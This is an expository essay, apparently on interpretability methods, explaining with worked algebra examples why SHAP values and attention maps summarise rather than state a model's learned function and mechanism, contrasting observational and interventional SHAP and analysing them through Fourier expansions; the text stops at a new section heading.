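# Why SHAP values and attention maps do not directly state what a model has learned

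## The claim, and what "learned structure" and "correlation" can mean

SHAP values and attention maps are two common ways to explain what a trained machine-learning model does. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, gives each input feature a number for its share in one prediction, and the shares add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. An attention map comes from a model that processes a sequence, such as a sentence, and shows how much weight each position has in a weighted sum that the model computes at another position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". People need tools like these because a model's builders do not know in advance what it will learn from its data.

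A familiar criticism is that these tools do not supply the missing knowledge either. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, write that traditional explanation methods typically identify correlations between inputs and outputs. They add that an attention map indicates where information may travel, but not always what the information is or whether the prediction depends on it. Scientists who use SHAP sometimes give this warning themselves. *ML-IAM v1.0* (2026), which describes machine-learned substitutes for integrated assessment models (large simulations of the economy and climate), states that "SHAP values indicate associations, not causal relationships."

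The criticism is plausible but hard to assess in this short form, because "correlation" and "learned structure" each have several meanings, and a method can fail under one meaning and pass under another.

### Function, mechanism, parameters

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function f_θ that turns an input x into a prediction f_θ(x). Here θ stands for the parameters, the numbers set during training. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity, with its one fitted constant, is the same kind of object as a neural network with a billion weights.

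Such an object has structure at three levels. The learned function is the mapping from inputs to outputs. The mechanism is the sequence of internal steps by which the model gets from one to the other. The parameters are the trained numbers themselves. A piece of school algebra is enough to pull the levels apart:

x₁² − x₂² = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂)

One program might compute x₁² − x₂² and another (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the first squares both numbers and subtracts to get 9 − 1 = 8. The second multiplies their sum, 4, by their difference, 2, and also gets 8. The programs agree on every pair of real numbers, so they compute the same function, but by different mechanisms. No table of inputs and outputs, however long, can show which program produced it.

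(On an actual computer the equality has a crack in it. Goldberg, in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, uses this same pair to show that equal formulas can round differently. With three significant digits, x₁ = 1.01 and x₂ = 1.00, the squares give 1.02 − 1.00 = 0.02, while the brackets give 2.01 × 0.01 = 0.0201, which is exact. Someone with enough digits could tell the programs apart from outside, but only because at that resolution they no longer compute quite the same function.)

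Suppose that training fits a model of the form (ax₁ + bx₂)(cx₁ + dx₂). The values 1, 1, 1, −1 give the function above, and so do 2, 2, ½, −½, by the same steps in the same order. The parameters differ, but the function and mechanism are the same, and nobody can interpret a without knowing the other three values. Suppose instead that training fits px₁² + qx₁x₂ + rx₂². Only the values 1, 0, −1 give the same function, and each number now has a meaning of its own. For example, q = 0 means that the function has no term in which the inputs multiply each other, so the effect of changing x₁ does not depend on x₂. A reader who saw only the factored form might well have guessed that it does.

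A function's parameterisation is the form in which it is written, which determines what each trained number stands for. For this criticism, a statement about learned structure is direct if it can be calculated from the model's parameterisation and its trained numbers. A conclusion that also depends on an assumption about what models of this kind usually do is an inference.

In neural networks, too, different mechanisms can compute the same function. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and a feed-forward chain without loops, and proves that the two have identical input–output behaviour at a fixed delay. Experiments that set the input and read the output at that delay cannot tell the two apart, however many trials are run. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on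 which network it is after about 17 trials.

Even access to a model's internals does not always settle what it has learned. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR perfectly. XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then listed the network's sub-networks and found many that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They also found several valid interpretations of what the units in a given sub-network do. Talk of "the" mechanism therefore presupposes some standard for what counts as a step. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of the same problem in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and distinguishes it from the non-uniqueness of parameters that the bracketed formula illustrates.

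### Three things that critics call correlation

In its plainest sense, "correlation" means an association between quantities in the data. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 software subscribers and trained a model to predict who would renew. The SHAP plots showed that customers who reported more bugs got higher predictions. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one had a slightly negative effect. But customers who badly needed the product both reported more bugs and renewed more often, and since need was not among the model's inputs, bug reports served as a proxy for it.

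The SHAP values in this example describe the model correctly, since the learned function does go up with bug reports. The mistake is to read them as a claim about customers, as a chief engineer would by introducing new bugs to raise sales. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler distinguish interpretability, which means being able to understand or approximate how a model reaches its output, from explainability, which means being able to map that understanding onto knowledge of the subject. The subscriber model is interpretable, but the SHAP values mislead when they are used to explain how customers behave. *ML-IAM v1.0* includes a caveat that seems to be mostly about explainability too, although it adds that for two of its models the values can also shift with the choice of background samples, which is a concern about the method.

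Critics also use "correlation" for a measured effect that doesn't reveal the mechanism. In the algebra example, raising x₁ from 3 to 4 changes the output from 8 to 15. This is a causal fact about the model, not a correlation in the statistician's sense, because someone changed the input and observed the result. The same fact holds for both programs. Much of what Sawant and Krejčí criticize as input–output correlations is of this kind. LIME, one of the methods they list, perturbs an input and fits a simple formula to the responses. Their complaint still holds if it is reworded to say that the effect is real but the steps behind it are unknown.

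The remaining meaning of "correlation" is an inference from a summary to a structure that only tends to accompany it. Physicists who train a network on particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, may want to know whether it relies on a jet's mass. They can train a second, simple model, called a probe, to predict the mass from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, that activity contains information about the mass, but Gambhir and colleagues point out that the network may not use it. An analyst who concludes that it does is relying on a tendency for networks to use the information they contain, and this network may be an exception. Someone who concludes that a word mattered because it has a large weight in an attention map is making the same kind of inference.

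### Intervention and ablation

An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal quantity, made to see its effect on the output. Changing x₁ from 3 to 4, an intervention on an input, could not distinguish the two programs, but intervening on an internal quantity can. If we overwrite the sum x₁ + x₂ with 0 while the bracket program is running, its output drops from 8 to 0. The program that squares first never computes that sum, and setting its first square to 0 gives −1.

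Both of these are ablations, interventions that remove a component or set it to a neutral value. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists several possible neutral values: zero, the component's mean, a random value, and a value resampled from elsewhere. The choice can change the conclusion. If the sum x₁ + x₂ averages 4 over the data, replacing it with its mean leaves the output at 8, and a component that seemed essential under zero ablation now seems to have no effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a study of pre-trained language models, reports that zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

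Careful internal interventions reveal differences between networks that task scores do not show. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence of zeros and ones has so far contained an odd number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then copied the activity of some hidden units from a run on one sequence into a run on another, and checked whether the output now followed the first sequence. The smallest group of units that carried the answer in this way had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Perfect accuracy on the task does not establish that the networks compute the same function on every possible input, and the group sizes depend on the success rate the researchers required, which was 90%.

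Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence of this kind using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Their running example is a chatbot that refuses some requests. If an analyst can predict refusals from the activity in some layer, that association supports the claim that refusal can be decoded there. If overwriting the activity changes how often the chatbot refuses, that intervention supports the claim that this edit affects refusal on the prompts tested. It does not show that the layer is the refusal mechanism, because another pathway might have the same effect. The top rung is for counterfactuals, such as what change would have made the chatbot refuse a particular prompt that it answered, and these require a model of what else stays fixed. Evidence on one rung is not enough to support claims on the next rung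 up. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They blame unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings.

### When an explanation is made, and what it rests on

"Post-hoc" and "correlational" mean different things, though critics often treat them as one charge against SHAP, which is a post-hoc method. Gambhir and colleagues define post-hoc interpretability as coming from analysis of an existing model, and intrinsic interpretability as coming from constraints or subject knowledge built into the model's design. "Post-hoc" therefore describes when interpretability is achieved, while "correlational" describes the evidence behind an explanation, and an explanation can be either one without being the other.

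Multiplying out the brackets of (2x₁ + 2x₂)(½x₁ − ½x₂) after training is a post-hoc method, yet it gives an exact statement of the learned function. Ablation is also post-hoc, and it gives causal evidence. Conversely, an intrinsic design can still require inference to interpret. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) classifies the older attention models as intrinsic because their builders put a readable weighted sum into the architecture. But the sum runs over intermediate representations from a recurrent network, which can mix words or move them about, so a weight on the fifth position need not be a weight on the fifth word. Reading the weights as word importance is therefore an inference from something that usually correlates with importance.

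*SPEAR* (2026), a framework for predicting the properties of materials, mixes the two criticisms. It objects to SHAP partly because analysts apply it after training, so SHAP has no influence on how the model learns, and nothing guarantees stable or physically consistent explanations. *SPEAR* instead shapes the attention weights during training. This may well make the maps steadier, but that would not necessarily make them better evidence about the learned function.

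### The claim as an argument

With these distinctions the criticism can take the form of four premises, each with a condition that would refute it.

1. SHAP values and attention maps are summaries: they leave out part of the learned structure. This would be false of a method whose numbers amounted to the model's full set of parameters or a complete record of its steps.
2. Different functions, or different mechanisms, can share a summary. A proof that in the class of models at issue each summary belongs to only one function and one mechanism would refute this.
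3. So reading structure off a summary takes further assumptions. An analyst who reliably picked out the right structure among models with the same summary, knowing nothing else about them, would be a counterexample.
4. In some parameterisations the parameters state the structure. This would be false if, in every parameterisation, one could read the trained numbers only with the help of the same kind of assumption.

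Different mechanisms can certainly share a summary if the method depends on a model only through its outputs. Given the same inputs and background data, such a method must return the same values for both programs in the algebra example. The claim that different functions can share a summary is stronger and initially less secure, and it depends on how many inputs the summary covers. The word "summary" fits attention weights less well, since the model itself uses them to produce its output.

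The quadratic formula is an example of parameters that specify the structure directly. It is unclear how far this extends to models that anyone would want to use, and Madsen and colleagues warn that many designs advertised as interpretable constrain only part of the network. Even a model with such parameters would still reflect associations in the data. The parameters of a linear regression fitted to the simulated subscribers would specify its function exactly, but the coefficient for bug reports would very likely be positive and would be no better guide for the chief engineer than the SHAP plot.

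## SHAP values, and when they report correlations in the data

SHAP values come in two main versions, and the criticism that they are only correlations is literally true of one of them. Both use the same formula from game theory, but they differ in how they define a model's output when some of its inputs are unknown, which the formula does not specify.

### The formula and its axioms

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The rule starts from a value function v, which gives the amount v(S) that each subset S of the team would earn on its own. Imagine the members joining one at a time, each adding something on arrival. A member's share is the average of what it adds over all possible orders of arrival. For M members, the share of member i is

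φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

where R runs over the M! orders and S_R is the set of members who arrive before i. Many orders have the same members before i. For a given set S there are |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! of them, so the formula can also run over sets:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

SHAP treats the features of one input as the team and the prediction as the earnings. The model's output when it has only the features in S is v(S), and φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i. An exact calculation needs v for all 2^M subsets of M features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, puts the practical limit at about 20 features. With more features, software has to sample or exploit the structure of a particular type of model.

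Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties, which Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, list as follows:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole team earns. For SHAP this is the prediction minus the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two members who would add the same amount to every subset get the same share.
- Dummy: a member who adds nothing to any subset gets nothing.
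- Additivity: if the earnings are the sum of two separate games, each share is the sum of the shares in those games.

The proof of uniqueness starts with a game that is worth a fixed amount if everyone in some group T is present, and nothing otherwise. Players outside T never add anything, so by the dummy property they get zero. Players in T are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split the amount equally. Every value function is a sum of games like this, so additivity determines every player's share.

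This uniqueness is the usual argument for SHAP, and it is a good one once v is fixed, but the axioms don't determine v. A trained model takes complete inputs. It has no output for "x₁ is 1 and x₂ is unknown", so somebody has to decide how to fill in x₂.

### Two ways to fill the gap

Both versions fill it with an average of the model's outputs over possible values of the hidden features. The observational value function is

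v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

This is the average output over cases in which the known features happen to have the values x_S. If tall people tend to be heavy, then knowing that someone is tall shifts the weights that go into the average. The interventional value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)]

where S̄ is the set of hidden features. The "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for setting a quantity, as opposed to observing it. The analyst sets the known features to x_S and draws the hidden ones from the whole population, so a tall person may get anybody's weight. Many papers call the two versions conditional and marginal. In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) the contrast is between changing knowledge and changing values.

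For example, suppose the model is f(x) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. Both features are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) with a correlation of 0.8, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

| Known features | Interventional v | Observational v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ in one entry, the one where only x₂ is known. There, the interventional average does not use x₂ and equals the population mean of x₁, which is 0. The observational average covers only cases with x₂ = 1, where x₁ averages 0.8.

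With two features there are two orders, so each share is the mean of two contributions. The interventional shares are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1
φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and the observational ones are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6
φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4

The observational version gives two fifths of the credit to x₂, which the model never uses. This breaks no axiom. The dummy property requires zero credit only for a feature that adds nothing to v, and x₂ adds something because knowing it improves a guess at the output.

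### When each version does better

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. They recommend interventional values for people who want to know about a particular model, and observational values for people who want to know about the data it came from. Two of them, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, introduced SHAP in 2017.

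The linear model f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with standard normal features and the input (1, 1, 1), shows how interventional and observational SHAP values can differ. If the features are independent, both sets of values equal the coefficients 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, the interventional values do not change, but the observational values become 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. At ρ = 0.8, x₂ and x₃ have observational values of 2.4 and 2.6, although their coefficients are 2 and 3. Anyone who mistook observational values for coefficients would conclude that the model weights the two features almost equally.

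The same thing happens with real data. Chen and colleagues took 25,535 people from NHANES, an American health survey, and fitted a linear model of death within five years to age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, so body mass index has an interventional SHAP value of zero for everyone. It still gets nonzero observational values because it correlates with features the model does use, and this reduces the credit those features receive. The observational importance of age therefore depends on whether the analyst includes body mass index in the explanation, even though the model stays the same.

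For a case where the model itself is what matters, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, reset up to ten of the top-ranked features to the population mean, one after another, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. The interventional ranking was almost certain to do better, because the log odds of a logistic regression are linear in the features. In a linear model, the interventional value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the coefficient and μᵢ the mean, and that is exactly how far the score drops when xᵢ is set to its mean. But the experiment does show how poor the observational ranking can be as advice, since applicants who followed it would end up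 changing features that the model doesn't use.

The experiment that favours observational values used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients, but Chen and colleagues simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model whose training penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes at each position in the list. The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and some of the dropped genes were true ones. Observational values give these genes credit because they are correlated with genes the model kept. They must also give some credit to genes that are merely correlated with a true one, but in this simulation the ranking was still better overall.

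Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, whose penalty lets correlated genes share the weight. Interventional values then recovered more true genes than they had from the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating what the observational values required took six hours. So even in an example chosen to favour observational values, they were compensating for a peculiarity of the lasso that the elastic net avoided.

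### The case for interventional values only

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) had already argued, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, that observational values are the wrong quantity. Explaining a model's output means explaining how its inputs affected it, and a program's inputs are causes of its output. Janzing and colleagues concede that this sounds trivial, but they use it to separate a person's true features from the numbers entered into the program. An analyst can change the age entered without changing the person's age. When the analyst sets some entries, the remaining entries keep the distribution they had, and the expected output is E[f(x_S, X_S̄)], the interventional value function. The derivation requires no theory of how age, income and health affect each other outside the computer.

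Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the observational expectation in 2017. It was hard to compute, so they approximated it by assuming independent features, which amounts to using the interventional expectation. Janzing and colleagues hold that the approximation happened to be correct and the definition was mistaken, and that researchers who try to improve SHAP with better estimates of the observational expectation are making it worse.

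They support this with simulations and data from smartphone motion sensors, where interventional values came much closer to the true contributions of the features in linear models. But they define the true contribution as αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which for a linear model is the interventional value itself. The experiments therefore show how much the versions differ, but not which one is preferable. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, make the general point that comparing attribution methods can't settle such a question, because the methods are based on different definitions of the true attributions.

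### Impossible inputs

The main objection to interventional values is that they depend on the model's output for inputs that could not occur. Combining one person's known features with another person's values for the hidden ones can produce somebody who graduated from high school before being born, or a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic. *Variable importance without impossible data* gives these examples and concludes that users cannot trust an explanation built on such cases. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) adds a case that is common in practice. If an engineer supplies a model with x₁, x₂ and their product x₃ = x₁x₂, almost every interventional query that hides x₃ alone gives the model a value for x₃ that does not equal x₁x₂.

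Suppose, as an extreme case, that x₁ and x₂ have mean zero and are always equal. The functions x₁ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ then agree on every input that can occur. At the input (1, 1), the interventional values are (1, 0) for the first function and (11, −10) for the second, while the observational values are (½, ½) for both.

A defender can reply that these are two different functions, and that interventional values correctly distinguish them. This is true, since the output at (1, 0) is part of the learned function. But no example in the data influenced that output, so Kumar and colleagues object that interventional values are sensitive to properties unrelated to what the model learned about its data. The dispute is partly over the meaning of "learned". The 11 and the −10 matter to someone who wants to know what this program will do with any input, but someone who wants to know only what it picked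 up from the data has good reason to ignore them.

The objection also matters in practice, as both Kumar and colleagues and Mase and colleagues argue, citing work by Dylan Slack and others. Slack's group built models that discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial mixtures that SHAP generates, and the resulting explanations made the models look fair. Interventional values would have misled an auditor who relied on them because they were faithful to the function on inputs that nobody would ever submit.

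### Credit for features that the model does not use

Observational values can be nonzero for a feature the model does not use. Janzing and colleagues see this as a defect, but others see it as the main reason to use them. A lender can discriminate without using race, for instance by using postcodes that correlate with it. Interventional values for race are then zero by construction, and an audit based on them would find no discrimination.

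In *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, Mase and colleagues tested an observational method on COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Their v(S) is the average prediction for people in the data set who match the defendant on the features in S, so it never needs an artificial input. The data covered 5,278 Black and White defendants from Broward County, Florida. Although race is not an input to COMPAS, the method gave it a positive share of the prediction for every Black defendant and a negative share for every White one. These shares averaged 0.067 and −0.101, where a prediction of 1 means "will reoffend" and 0 means "will not".

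COMPAS is proprietary, and Mase and colleagues had no access to the model, only to a list of its predictions and a list of personal details. This helps auditors, who can use the method without running the model. For the same reason, the results cannot show how the model uses its inputs. They show that race and the predictions are associated in this population, even after some adjustment for age, sex, charge and prior convictions. They do not establish which inputs account for the association or whether it is unjust.

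Observational credit also depends on which features are listed. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding an exact copy of a feature can change every feature's share, although the model and its predictions stay the same. In the example with f(x) = x₁, adding a copy of the unused x₂ lowers the share of x₁ from 0.6 to about 0.47, while x₂ and its copy get about 0.27 each. Together, the two features that the model ignores now have more credit than the one it uses. Two auditors who treat redundant columns differently would therefore publish different findings about the same model.

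Some researchers look for a position in between. *RelShap* (2026) deals with features computed from other features. In its example, the model is αx₁ + βx₂, and x₁ determines x₂. Interventional values give x₂ all the credit for βx₂. If the calculation accounts for the dependence between the features, exactly half of that credit moves to x₁. This may well be the better answer for deciding what to measure, but α and β are the same in both calculations. The credit moves because of how the data set was put together.

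### What the software computes

Researchers still disagree about which value function to use. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) notes that theoretical criteria for choosing one have only recently been developed. Sarpong and Commey, writing in July 2026, say the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, and want every study to state which one it used. For tabular data, they recommend interventional values by default, with a discussion of observational values where features depend on each other meaningfully, such as when one column is a function of another.

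Users who keep the default settings may get neither version. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of the widely used tree software default to the interventional version. But the SHAP documentation for tree models says the default setting, "auto", gives interventional values only if the user supplies a background data set. Otherwise, the software uses a method called "tree_path_dependent". A second package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent method for trees by default. For linear models, SHAP offers both main versions, and its documentation describes them, in the terms of Chen and colleagues, as "true to the model" and "true to the data".

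The path-dependent method works down the decision tree, following the same branch as the input at each split on a known feature. At a split on a hidden feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went each way. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that this method does not estimate either version of the average, even with very large data sets, although it resembles an estimate of the observational average and Kumar and colleagues classify it as one. The paper also shows that two trees computing the same function can get different feature rankings.

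A tree with two questions is enough to see why. Let the output be 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Of 100 training examples, 40 have both features equal to 1, 40 have neither, and 10 have each feature alone. One tree asks about x₁ first, and about x₂ only if x₁ is 1. For the input (1, 1), the path-dependent v is 0.4 with nothing known, 0.8 with x₁, 0.5 with x₂ and 1 with both, so the shares are 0.45 for x₁ and 0.15 for x₂. A tree that asks about x₂ first computes the same function and gets the shares the other way round. Interventional and observational values are 0.3 for each feature in both trees. (They agree here although the features are correlated, so Sarpong and Commey go slightly too far when they write that the two versions always differ unless the features are independent.)

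The shares depend on the order of the questions, which is part of the tree's mechanism, but a reader can't recover that order from them. They combine the effects of the function, the training data and the layout of the tree, yet a user who sees 0.45 against 0.15 will naturally take it to mean that x₁ matters three times as much.

### Which version is a correlation

Sarpong and Commey warn that attribution methods compute associations, and they make no exception for interventional values. They use "association" in what they call a loose sense, which includes sensitivity and marginal contribution. Their warning is aimed at people who read attributions as causal effects in the world, and it is sound for that purpose. But it blurs a difference between the two versions of SHAP values that can be stated exactly.

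For the model f(x) = x₁ and the input (1, 1), the observational share of x₂ is ρ/2, half the correlation coefficient. If the features are independent, this share is zero. If the correlation is −0.8, the share of x₂ is −0.4 and that of x₁ is 1.4. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the correlation in the data. In general, observational values describe the model alone only when the features are independent.

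The interventional share of x₂ is zero at every correlation. Each term v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) in an interventional Shapley value is the average change in the output when an analyst, having set the features in S, also sets feature i. Anyone with the model can run that experiment, and no hidden common cause can confound it because the analyst chooses the inputs. An interventional Shapley value is therefore an average of causal effects of the model's inputs on its output.

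An interventional value is still an average over a population and over all orders of the features, and both affect it. For f(x) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with the same standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8, each feature has an interventional value of only 0.1, even though setting either one to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0. The values are small because they divide up the difference from the average prediction, and the average of x₁x₂ over this population is already 0.8. With independent features, they would be 0.5 each. Setting the known features removes their correlation with the hidden ones, but the hidden features stay correlated with each other, so correlations in the data can still affect the size of an interventional value. They cannot give a nonzero value to a feature that the function ignores.

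Interventional SHAP values also don't describe the steps inside the model, since the two programs for x₁² − x₂² get identical values. The causal effects they describe are those of changing a program's inputs, and Janzing and colleagues claim no more than this. We can compute how much the model's score would change if a rejected applicant's form listed a higher income. But if the applicant actually earned more, their debts and number of accounts might change too, and no version of SHAP contains the information needed to determine how.

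## What a SHAP value leaves open about the function

Interventional SHAP values measure real effects of a program's inputs, but they summarize a large number of effects in one number per feature. How much information this loses depends on which functions have the same SHAP values. This has an exact answer if each feature has only two possible values and the features are independent, so that observational and interventional values agree.

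### Functions as sums of products

Call the two values 1 and −1. A function of two such features has four possible inputs, and it can always take the form

f(x₁, x₂) = a + b·x₁ + c·x₂ + d·x₁x₂

because four numbers are enough to match four outputs. Take the decision tree from the last section, which outputs 1 when both features are "on" and 0 otherwise. With 1 for on and −1 for off, a, b, c and d are all ¼. At (1, 1) the terms add up to 1. At every other input two of them are positive and two negative, so they cancel.

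With M features there is one term for each of the 2^M subsets S:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) · Π_{i∈S} xᵢ

This is the Fourier expansion of the function, and the numbers f̂(S) are its Fourier coefficients. The products take the place of the sine waves in the Fourier analysis of sound. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) explains that every function of ±1 features has exactly one such expansion. The coefficient of a product is the average, over all 2^M inputs, of the output times that product. This average isolates one coefficient because the products are orthogonal. Multiplying two different products together gives 1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half, so the other terms average to zero.

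The coefficient of x₁ measures how much the output follows x₁ on its own, averaged over the other features. The coefficient of x₁x₂ measures how much the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. Anyone who has the full list of coefficients can calculate the output for any input.

### From coefficients to SHAP values

Suppose that each feature is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A hidden feature then averages to zero, and every term that contains it drops out of the value function:

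v(∅) = a
v({1}) = a + b·x₁
v({2}) = a + c·x₂
v({1, 2}) = a + b·x₁ + c·x₂ + d·x₁x₂

The SHAP value of x₁ is the mean of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

φ₁ = ½(b·x₁) + ½(b·x₁ + d·x₁x₂) = b·x₁ + ½·d·x₁x₂

So x₁ gets the whole of its own term and half of the shared one. Morales (2025), in *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*, proves the general rule, which for ±1 features is

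φᵢ(x) = Σ_{S∋i} f̂(S) · Π_{j∈S} xⱼ / |S|

A feature's SHAP value at x is a sum over all terms that contain the feature. Each term contributes its value at x divided by the number of features in it. Morales's proof also covers features with more than two values and unequal probabilities, but it requires the features to be independent. For these features, the proof replaces the products with other orthogonal patterns.

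The rule follows almost directly from Shapley's axioms. A term such as x₁x₂x₃ contributes nothing to v until all three features are known, and then it contributes its full value. This is the game from Shapley's uniqueness proof, so the three features split the value equally.

Morales also bounds how much dropping terms from the expansion can change the SHAP values. The bound shrinks with the average squared difference between the full function and the shortened one, so functions that are close on average have similar SHAP values. A person reading an explanation needs the converse, but similar SHAP values don't imply similar functions.

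### Two functions with the same explanation

Let f = x₁x₂ and g = (x₁ + x₂)/2, where −1 stands for true and 1 for false. Then f is XOR, and g is the average of the two features. The Fourier expansion of f has a single term, which contains both features, while that of g has two terms, one for each feature.

| Input | f | SHAP values for f | g | SHAP values for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | ½, ½ | 1 | ½, ½ |
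| (1, −1) | −1 | −½, −½ | 0 | ½, −½ |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −½, −½ | 0 | −½, ½ |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | ½, ½ | −1 | −½, −½ |

The functions f and g have the same average output, and at (1, 1) they also have the same output and SHAP values. But flipping x₁ to −1 takes f from 1 to −1 and g from 1 to 0. If a loan required a score above −½, an applicant scored by f would no longer qualify after the flip but one scored by g would, even though their original SHAP values were identical.

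Features are usually ranked overall by their mean absolute SHAP value across the data. This value is ½ for both features in both functions, so a bar chart of feature importance would look the same for XOR as for an average.

Still, the rows of the table do differ, and the full set of SHAP values, together with the average prediction, determines the function. By the efficiency axiom, adding the average prediction to the sum of the SHAP values at any input gives the model's output for that input. This refutes the first premise of the criticism for the complete table, as far as the learned function is concerned. The refutation is modest, because running the model on every input would give the same outputs. With 30 binary features, the table has more than a billion rows. In practice, people look at one row or an average over rows, and these do lose information about the function.

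If we plot the SHAP value of x₁ against x₁ itself, g gives one point at x₁ = 1, and f gives two, with SHAP values of ½ and −½. This vertical spread shows that x₁ interacts with at least one other feature, but not which. In a model with many features, many different interactions could produce the same spread.

One explanation can also suggest that the wrong feature matters. Consider

h = ½ + ½·x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

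which equals 1 whenever x₁ = 1, whatever x₂ is. When x₁ = −1 it equals 2 or −2, depending on x₂. At (1, 1) the formula gives x₁ a SHAP value of 0 and x₂ a value of ½. But changing x₂ alone has no effect at this input, while changing x₁ alone moves the output from 1 to 2. The zero comes from a cancellation: x₁ raises the average output from ½ to 1 when it comes first, and lowers it from 1½ to 1 when it comes second. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects examples in which a relevant feature has a score of zero and the others do not, including some with continuous models, and calls such scores misleading. They are correct as averages of effects. The trouble is that people read a zero as "no effect".

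If the features are independent, checking more inputs can show whether a zero SHAP value at one input is a coincidence. When the SHAP value of xᵢ is zero at every input, the orthogonality of the products forces every coefficient that involves xᵢ to be zero, so the function ignores xᵢ. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) give a counterexample for dependent features in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. Their data lie on a ring in the plane, and the function clearly varies with both coordinates, but the interventional SHAP value of the first coordinate is zero at every point of the ring. By efficiency, the second coordinate then gets all the credit at every point. They used a linear program to choose the function's values away from the ring so that the effects cancelled on it.

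This gap matters in practice because scientists in many fields drop features whose average SHAP values are small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the gap closes if the analyst also computes SHAP values at every combination of individually possible feature values. On that larger set, a feature's SHAP values are zero everywhere if and only if the function ignores the feature. In practice, the analyst can shuffle each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values. The guarantee extends to small averages and to KernelSHAP, the most popular way of approximating SHAP values. However, this method relies on more of the impossible inputs that critics of interventional values distrust. It also shows only whether the function uses a feature, so it cannot distinguish f from g.

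### Giving interactions their own numbers

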